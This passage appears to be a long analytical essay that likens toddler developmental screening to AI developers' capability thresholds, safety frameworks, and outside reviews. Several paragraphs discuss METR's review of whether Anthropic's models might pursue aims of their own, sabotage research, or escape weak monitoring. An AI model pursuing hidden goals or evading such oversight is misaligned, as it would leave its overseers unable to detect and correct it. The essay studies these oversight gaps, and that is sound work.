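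The sequence resembles the questionnaire, the interview and the diagnostic evaluation, although the Forum presents it as a conceptual guide. Developers often run the assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them. For instance, a trial with novices may show that the experts were wrong about the obstacle, which would invalidate earlier bottleneck assessments. A developer may also respond to a failed bottleneck assessment by adding safeguards at once instead of running a simulation, but it may then never learn how dangerous its model was. Paediatricians intervene early and also carry out the diagnostic evaluation, since early intervention does not replace it.

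### Anthropic's comprehensive assessment

Anthropic set out a more formal version of the full assessment in its May 2025 policy. When a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, the company had to show that it was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even allowing for ordinary improvements in how people prompt and adapt it. The case had four parts:

1. **Threat models.** Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious ways of causing the harm, and argue convincingly that it had not left out any that carried substantial risk.
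2. **Evaluations.** Tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff also had to explain the results and check that a low score was not the fault of the test.
3. **Elicitation.** Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's had to try to get useful help from the model and fail. They had to use a version without safety training.
4. **Forecasting.** Staff had to estimate informally how much the results would improve before the next assessment.

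Staff then wrote a report arguing that the threshold was still far enough away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough. If they chose to release the model, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

The most important rule was that if Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and examine the model again to confirm that it did not need the next set, ASL-4. Anthropic expected that this uncertainty could last for a long time.

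This rule requires safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is not dangerous, so bad testing should leave the question open and bring the safeguards into force. If the developer instead had to prove danger before adding safeguards, it could avoid them by testing badly. The rule only works if the people judging the case recognise bad testing, and here they were two of the company's own senior staff.

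The policy also covered the period before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic could block the model's answers in the dangerous area, have a weaker model answer instead, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. It could keep the weights on an isolated network. If none of these measures gave enough protection, it would withdraw the model or, for a security problem, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the stronger security was in place.

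### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used this reasoning on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it had not established whether the model had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models, but the new model's knowledge had improved enough that the company could no longer do so.

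One test was a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic judged this close enough to a worrying level that it could not clear the model. The result also could not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, partly because a written plan is still a long way from a weapon.

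The safeguards were fairly narrow. Automated classifiers checked conversations for a limited class of questions about dangerous weapons and blocked the answers, while new security controls made the weights harder to steal. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the ordinary standard.

Anthropic argued that acting early would let it practise with the safeguards and improve them before it was certain they were needed. This is a good argument, since such filters usually need adjusting once people start using them. Some of the burden fell on legitimate researchers whose questions a classifier flagged as dangerous. A weakness of the rule is that it never required Anthropic to find out whether the model needed the safeguards. A paediatrician who refers a child for therapy without a diagnosis also arranges an evaluation to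 find out what is wrong. With the safeguards already in place, a developer has less reason to pay for the expensive trial that would show whether the model needs them.

### Google's response plans

Google leaves more to judgement after an alarm. The response plan that follows the experts' analysis usually centres on safeguards, but Google may wait until a model reaches a tracked or critical level to decide their details, based on the threats at that time. If a model has reached a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

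In that final judgement, Google may consider what other companies' models can already do, whereas a paediatrician would not withhold therapy from a child because other children in the nursery were also delayed. If rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more may add little risk. This holds for a single release, but every company can make the same argument about the others' models.

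After a false alarm, the plan may also include moving the alert threshold. Google doesn't specify the direction, but the natural change is upwards.

There is a reasonable case for raising the threshold. Staff set it before they had seen a model near it, and the examination gives them better information. Also, if every later version is above the current threshold, staff learn nothing new when the next one crosses it, whereas a higher threshold would alert them to further progress.

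The main objection is still that Google would be using one model both to set the new line and to check it. The experts may also be wrong about the distance to the critical level, in which case raising the line removes the next chance to discover the mistake.

A developer could get most of the benefit of replacing a threshold by keeping it and adding a second, higher one. The first would still show that a model needed attention, and the second would give a new warning. A developer that does replace the threshold should record the reason, have people outside the model's team approve the change, and apply the new threshold only from the next model onwards.

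### When there are not enough specialists

All of this assumes that someone is available to do the full assessment. In August 2026, the Connaught Telegraph's *Over 23,000 children overdue disability assessments as backlog grows* reported that the number of Irish children waiting past the due date had risen 6.9% in three months. That is about 1,500 more children, so an extra 500 assessments a month would only have stopped the list from growing.

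Kurmashev and Karaieva report similar problems elsewhere. In a British survey, only 17.9% of autism services said they always met the national guidance on assessment. Referrals rose by 115% between 2015 and 2019, while funding stayed constant or fell at about three quarters of services. In one British study, the average time to a diagnosis was 375 days. In a large American network, the average time from the first developmental screen to an autism diagnosis was 26.9 months.

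More screening can make this worse, because it can send more children to the same few specialists, and a child with a severe delay may wait behind several children who were flagged by mistake. Kurmashev and Karaieva therefore recommend sorting referrals by need and giving some groups a faster route.

AI developers can run short of specialists too. Few people know enough about both biological weapons and language models to design a good test, and outside evaluators may get only a few days with a model. But unlike a clinic, which can't pause a child's development, a developer can pause a model's development until the specialists are ready.

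Magic, an American start-up that builds AI for programming, committed to this in a 2024 policy. The policy used the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench as a screen, with a cut-off of 50%. Once a model exceeded the cut-off, Magic would test it for dangerous capabilities. If the company had not developed adequate tests by then, it would halt model development until they were ready.

Under this commitment, Magic would lose development time for every week its tests were late, so it has a strong reason to build them before it needs them. A clinic's waiting list, by contrast, mostly hurts families, who cannot train more psychologists. But Magic would itself interpret the word "adequate" in the commitment, probably while its engineers were waiting to resume work. Its competitors would not have to stop, which gives a company that is behind on its tests a reason to settle for poor ones.

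### One child and one model version

Suppose an 18-month-old girl comes in for a routine check-up, and an AI company finishes a new version of its model. The clinic follows the M-CHAT-R/F rules, and the company follows the rules Anthropic had in 2025.

| | The child | The model version |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Her father's answers score 5, in the middle band | Automated tests show a five-fold rise in effective compute since the last full assessment |
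| Second look | In the interview, three of the five answers still score, so the screen is positive | None, because a rise of four-fold or more leads directly to the full assessment |
| What is known so far | She has perhaps a one in five chance of autism, and a much higher chance of some delay | The model is more capable, but may be no more dangerous |
| In the meantime | The doctor refers her for early intervention and evaluation, and speech therapy begins | The company delays the release and tests a copy without safety training |
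| Full assessment | After a wait of about a year, specialists spend some 11 hours on her case | Staff spend about a month on the four parts of the assessment |
| Finding | She has a language delay but not autism | The tests neither show that the model could help a novice make a weapon nor rule it out |
| Decision | Speech therapy continues, and so do her routine checks | The company adds the stronger safeguards, confirms that the next level is not needed, and releases the model |

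The girl is two and a half when the specialists see her. She has changed a good deal since she was screened, after a year of growth and some months of therapy. If she has caught up, they may not be able to tell whether the therapy worked or the screen was wrong. The company, by contrast, can keep an exact copy of its model and retest it whenever a better test becomes available.

Specialists can settle whether a child has a language delay because they have seen thousands of them. The company's experts have never seen a model that enabled an amateur to build a weapon, so they have nothing to compare their results with and can't settle whether this model would. They therefore follow the rule for uncertain cases, and a better test could later show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

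### Who benefits from a finding

A diagnosis gives a child access to help. Wallis and colleagues note that once doctors confirm autism, the early intervention team may add therapies designed for it, such as behavioural therapy. Help can be slow to arrive. Wojcicki and Wall (2026), in *Medicaid kids with autism are diagnosed at 5*, write that American children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, wait another 201 days for help after the diagnosis. Some parents dread the label, but a family that suspects a problem generally has good reason to want an answer, and parents often press reluctant doctors to look further.

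A finding that a model is dangerous brings its developer no comparable benefit. The developer has to pay for security, build safeguards that annoy some customers, and perhaps delay a product because of a result its own staff produced. Nobody presses for the examination as a parent would, and the people most at risk from a missed danger don't know that the test is taking place.

Clinics therefore have to help families who want an assessment get one, while AI companies have to make sure that an unwelcome result reaches someone who will act on it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who build a model and those who assess it, and clear responsibility for decisions based on the results. Anthropic's 2025 policy let employees report possible violations anonymously, but the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helped decide whether a model was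 safe to release.

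## Judging whether the screening does any good

Screening may leave children no better off, even if the clinic chooses good markers, sets a sensible cut-off and follows up every positive result. Some children would have caught up on their own, and for others therapy might have worked just as well a year later. Public health researchers therefore judge a screening programme by both the accuracy of its test and whether the people offered screening do better.

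### Ten conditions from 1968

The usual starting point is Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, which the World Health Organization published in 1968. It lists ten conditions for a worthwhile programme:

1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The condition has a recognisable early stage.
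5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Researchers understand how the condition develops without treatment.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
10. Screening is a continuing process, not a one-off project.

Only one of the ten criteria is about the accuracy of the test. Newborn screening for phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder, meets the criteria well. Without treatment, the disorder causes severe intellectual disability. A special diet prevents most of the damage, but it has to start in the first weeks of life, before parents could notice anything wrong.

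Developmental delay is a harder case. *Screening for language and speech delay in children under five years* (Jullien, 2021) quotes Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, which knew of no developmental assessment after the newborn period that experts generally accept as meeting the conditions for screening. Researchers lacked a sufficiently accurate test, proof that screening was worth its cost, and evidence that early help works better than waiting for a problem to appear. The college stressed that this was an absence of evidence, not evidence that screening fails.

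There is decent evidence that therapy works. In the trials that Jullien describes, it helped in 6 of 11 comparisons for language delay, 6 of 8 for speech sounds and both comparisons for fluency problems. But most of the children entered these trials because a parent or teacher was worried about them. A child flagged only by a questionnaire may have a milder problem and a better chance of outgrowing it, so therapy could help less.

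### The Philadelphia trial

The best-known trial of general developmental screening is Guevara and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Developmental Screening in an Urban Setting* (2013). Between late 2008 and mid-2010, they enrolled 2,103 children under 30 months, mostly from poor families, at four practices in Philadelphia. They excluded children who were born early, had a known genetic syndrome or were already receiving early intervention.

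Researchers assigned each child at random to one of three groups. Two groups were screened with the Ages and Stages Questionnaire and the M-CHAT, one of them with help from extra office staff. In the third group, doctors relied on surveillance alone.

| | Screening with office help | Screening without help | Surveillance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified with a delay | 23.0% | 26.8% | 13.0% |
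| Referred to early intervention | 19.9% | 17.5% | 10.2% |
| Found eligible for early intervention | 7.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Eligible, as a share of those referred | 35% | 30% | 29% |

The first row is weak evidence, because a questionnaire will flag more children than a conversation. Eligibility is much better evidence, because it required an evaluation after the screen. Screening with office help found one extra eligible child for every 25 children in the group, and screening without it found one for about every 43. The last row is the most surprising, because screening nearly doubled the number of referrals, yet a referral was at least as likely as before to lead to an eligible child. Screened children also reached each stage sooner.

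The trial did not measure whether the extra children identified by screening later spoke better or did better at school, which is the purpose of a place in a therapy programme. Morelli and colleagues followed the two screened groups from this trial and found that many children never got as far as an evaluation.

A trial of later outcomes would have to be much larger. If screening lowered the share of children who end up in a special school from 3.7% to 2.7%, researchers would need about 4,850 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they would have to follow them for years.

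A large Dutch trial tested screening for language delay alone. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Screening for Language Delay in Toddlers* (van Agt et al., 2007) reported on 9,419 children whose doctors either screened them twice, before or around their second birthday, or gave them the usual care. By age 8, 2.7% of the screened group had attended a special school, against 3.7% of the others. This is the best evidence that screening can improve children's long-term outcomes, but the researchers had outcomes for only 57% of the children. Even a slight difference between the families who dropped out of the two groups could account for a gap of one percentage point.

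### The same evidence and different advice

Official bodies have read much the same research and reached different conclusions. Most of the statements in the table come from Jullien and a companion review, *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* (Jullien, 2021).

| Body | Year | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Pediatrics | 2020 | Screen every child for delay and for autism |
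| Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care | 2016 | Do not use standardised screens at ages 1 to 4 if there are no signs of delay and neither parents nor clinicians are concerned (strong recommendation, low-quality evidence) |
| US Preventive Services Task Force, speech and language | 2015 | Insufficient evidence to judge |
| US Preventive Services Task Force, autism | 2016 | Insufficient evidence to judge where nobody is concerned |
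| UK National Screening Committee | 2005 (speech), 2012 (autism) | No national programme |
| PrevInfad, a Spanish paediatric group | 2017 | Screen children at high risk of autism, but not all children |

The US task force repeated its conclusion on speech and language in January 2024, and it does not appear to have replaced its statement on autism. A finding of "insufficient" evidence is a recommendation neither for nor against screening, so an American doctor can follow the academy without contradicting the task force.

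Some therapies help children whose parents noticed a problem, and in one trial screening found about twice as many children who qualified for help. Supporters of universal screening can reasonably assume that the same therapies do some good for the extra children. An unnecessary course of speech therapy does little harm. A trial to test the assumption conclusively would take a decade, and in that time a generation of toddlers would pass the age at which help might matter most. Parents who are unsure what is normal, or who find it hard to raise a worry with a doctor, probably gain the most from a routine questionnaire.

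The Canadian task force's position is also stronger than it first looks. It applies only to children nobody is concerned about, and screens perform worst in those children. In Toronto, about nine in ten positive results were false alarms. Each false alarm uses an appointment that a child with an obvious delay is waiting for. Alert clinicians may also find more cases than a questionnaire does. In a Dutch study of 31,724 children that Jullien describes, surveillance and professional concern identified 39 children with autism, while the screening questionnaire identified 18. A task force can therefore recommend strongly against a practice on poor evidence if the harms are certain and the benefit is not.

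The Philadelphia trial shows that screening finds quite a few children whom surveillance misses. Whether the academy or the Canadians are right depends on whether early therapy changes these children's lives or most of them would have caught up anyway. Apart from the Dutch language trial, hardly anyone has measured how much difference early therapy makes.

### What would count as success for a capability threshold

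People who design AI thresholds have an even harder problem, because success means that a disaster doesn't happen. Suppose the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe is 1% a year without thresholds and 0.5% with them. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90% without thresholds and 95% with them. Such a decade would therefore be almost no evidence that the thresholds had worked, even if they had halved the risk.

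That leaves intermediate measures like the ones in Philadelphia. A threshold does good if a test result leads a developer to add a safeguard it would not otherwise have added in time, and that safeguard stops someone from causing harm.

There is some evidence for both steps. When Anthropic (2026) announced Version 3.0 of its policy in February, it wrote that its earlier thresholds had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In an October reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

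Neither point is conclusive. Anthropic might have built the filters without a formal threshold, since no AI company wants its product to have helped a terrorist. Nobody knows how many blocked users could have made a weapon, just as nobody knows how many flagged toddlers would have caught up on their own.

A developer could get closer to a proper comparison with little extra work. Before each full assessment, staff could write down which safeguards they would apply without the results, then record afterwards whether the results changed the plan. If the plan never changed over several years, the assessments would be an expensive formality. Frequent changes would give the developer evidence similar to the gap between screening and surveillance in Philadelphia.

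### Why Anthropic loosened its thresholds

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a threshold system works in practice, and part of it describes failure. In its 2025 policy, the company committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened the link between thresholds and preset safeguards.

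Anthropic's first reason was that models did not cross the thresholds cleanly. The company had expected each crossing to be a clear event that it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act too, but it found the preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing such easy tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes.

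The same thing happened with automated research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That is a sensible response to an unreliable screen, because each of those models gets a closer examination.

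Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with testing. American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and federal action on safety had barely begun. Some of the safeguards for more dangerous models were also more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

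By Wilson and Jungner's standards, Anthropic had a quick test that flagged every new model, a full assessment that could not reach a diagnosis, and no available treatment for the most severe cases. A public health committee would not approve such a screening programme. But the committee could tell doctors to wait for better tests, and the disease would stay the same in the meantime, whereas AI companies keep releasing stronger models.

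### What replaced the old commitments

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the old and new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic still promises at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The stronger safeguards it used to require for more capable models are now mostly recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic adopts if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also publishes risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of non-binding safety goals.

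The biggest loss was the implied promise to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop developing or releasing any model it could not make safe enough. Under the April revision of the new policy, the company remains free to pause but does not promise to.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later accepted it. The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund think being honest about these limits is better than leaving in place a promise that the company would probably break. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model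 with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Other critics are less forgiving. In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitments among nine complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety far outweigh the complaints. That may be true, but it does not address the complaint about the commitments. People wanted them because they would bind the company when flexibility looked attractive.

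The argument about incentives is better, but a milder rule may also prevent less harm each time it applies. Suppose a strict rule would prevent all of the harm whenever the company admits a crossing, but the company admits only 30% of crossings. A mild rule would prevent 20% of the harm, and the company would admit 90% of crossings. The strict rule would then prevent 30% of the harm overall and the mild one 18%. These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily favour the mild rule, but more honest results are an improvement only if the response still prevents enough of the harm.

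In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 attached only modest duties to that threshold, mainly to pursue the relevant goals in the company's own roadmap. Lighter duties make it easier for a company to admit that it has met a threshold, but they also mean that the admission changes less.

### Grading what developers promise

Outsiders can at least check whether a company's policy is specific enough to tell if the company has kept it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

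| | Median | Best company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best policy on every criterion. That score is three times the overall median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance, where good practices already exist in other industries. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a senior risk officer in any detail. No company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering kinds of danger not already on its list. Paediatricians allow for unlisted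 problems by asking parents an open question about any concerns.

The scores are low partly because of the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, and nuclear operators have had decades to write their procedures. The ranking also depends heavily on what graders count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that they work for SaferAI, which helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third.

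More importantly, they graded documents, so a company could score well for having a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything or ignored its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Anthropic's score is also for its 2025 policy, which Version 3.0 has replaced. Grading documents is like inspecting a clinic's written screening protocol without looking at any patients, which is useful mainly for finding clinics that have no protocol.

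### METR's reviews of Anthropic's conclusions

In 2026, METR reviewed sections of two of Anthropic's risk reports. Both times it agreed with the conclusion but had serious doubts about the argument for it.

METR's review in May covered the February report, in which Anthropic put the risk from automated research at "very low". Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

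In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic had rated this risk "low" as of July. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

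The third review, in November, reached a similar conclusion about automated research, and it was also unclear whether the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can easily be right that its models are safe while dangerous ones are still rare, just as a doctor who reassures every family without using a questionnaire will usually be right. A screening programme needs to notice the first dangerous model, and METR said in October that the screening might not do so for misalignment. If the models' limited abilities are keeping this risk low, that protection will weaken as they improve.

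Outside reviewers can get ambiguous results too. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on general trends and partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

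### Who gains from a pass

A paediatrician has little to gain from a child's score. A positive result means paperwork and a difficult conversation, so a busy doctor might slightly prefer that the child pass, but the clinic earns about the same either way. The doctor did not design the questionnaire and has no stake in whether the child looks advanced.

An AI developer designs the test, runs it, marks it and decides what the result means, and a pass lets it sell the model. This conflict of interest can affect the result even if nobody cheats. Staff make dozens of defensible choices in an assessment, such as how long to keep trying after a failure or how to score a refusal. If each choice slightly favours a pass, together they can make the result badly wrong.

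Self-assessment can still produce unwelcome findings. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its risk estimates in two of four areas, though neither went above "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These admissions count in the company's favour, but the public knows about the lapses only because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found.

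### What outside reviewers can see and say

An outside reviewer needs access to the evidence and the freedom to publish what it shows. METR's access and freedom to publish have varied in its recent work at Anthropic.

| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
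| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's assessment but nothing from the review, for which METR had seen little by comparison. This is unsurprising because a company has more to lose from publication when the reviewer has learned more about how it builds its models. Giving reviewers more access therefore tends to conflict with publishing what they find. The terms of METR's assessment partly solved this by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Readers then know that they have not seen the full argument, though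 they cannot check it.

The embedded team is the most ambitious arrangement so far. Amodei promised it in September 2026 and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The team has six people, with company hardware and a workspace, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that the arrangement raised questions about independence.

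Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such a team could not do the job, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A bank cannot end its supervisor's access in this way. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

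These are fair criticisms of METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to do without it, because METR has published criticism that Anthropic surely did not welcome. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Working with several companies makes METR less dependent on the goodwill of any one.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This could take the decision away from the company's managers. But the trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

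### Hired auditors

An experiment in an unrelated industry provides good evidence on what makes auditors honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team check some readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories then polluted less.

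The developmental screening trials mostly lack that last result, a measured improvement in the outcome itself. The reform kept the same pollution test and changed only who chose, paid and checked the people who ran it.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. The deadline comes from voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. If the companies also choose and pay the auditors themselves, they will repeat the arrangement that produced false passes in Gujarat.
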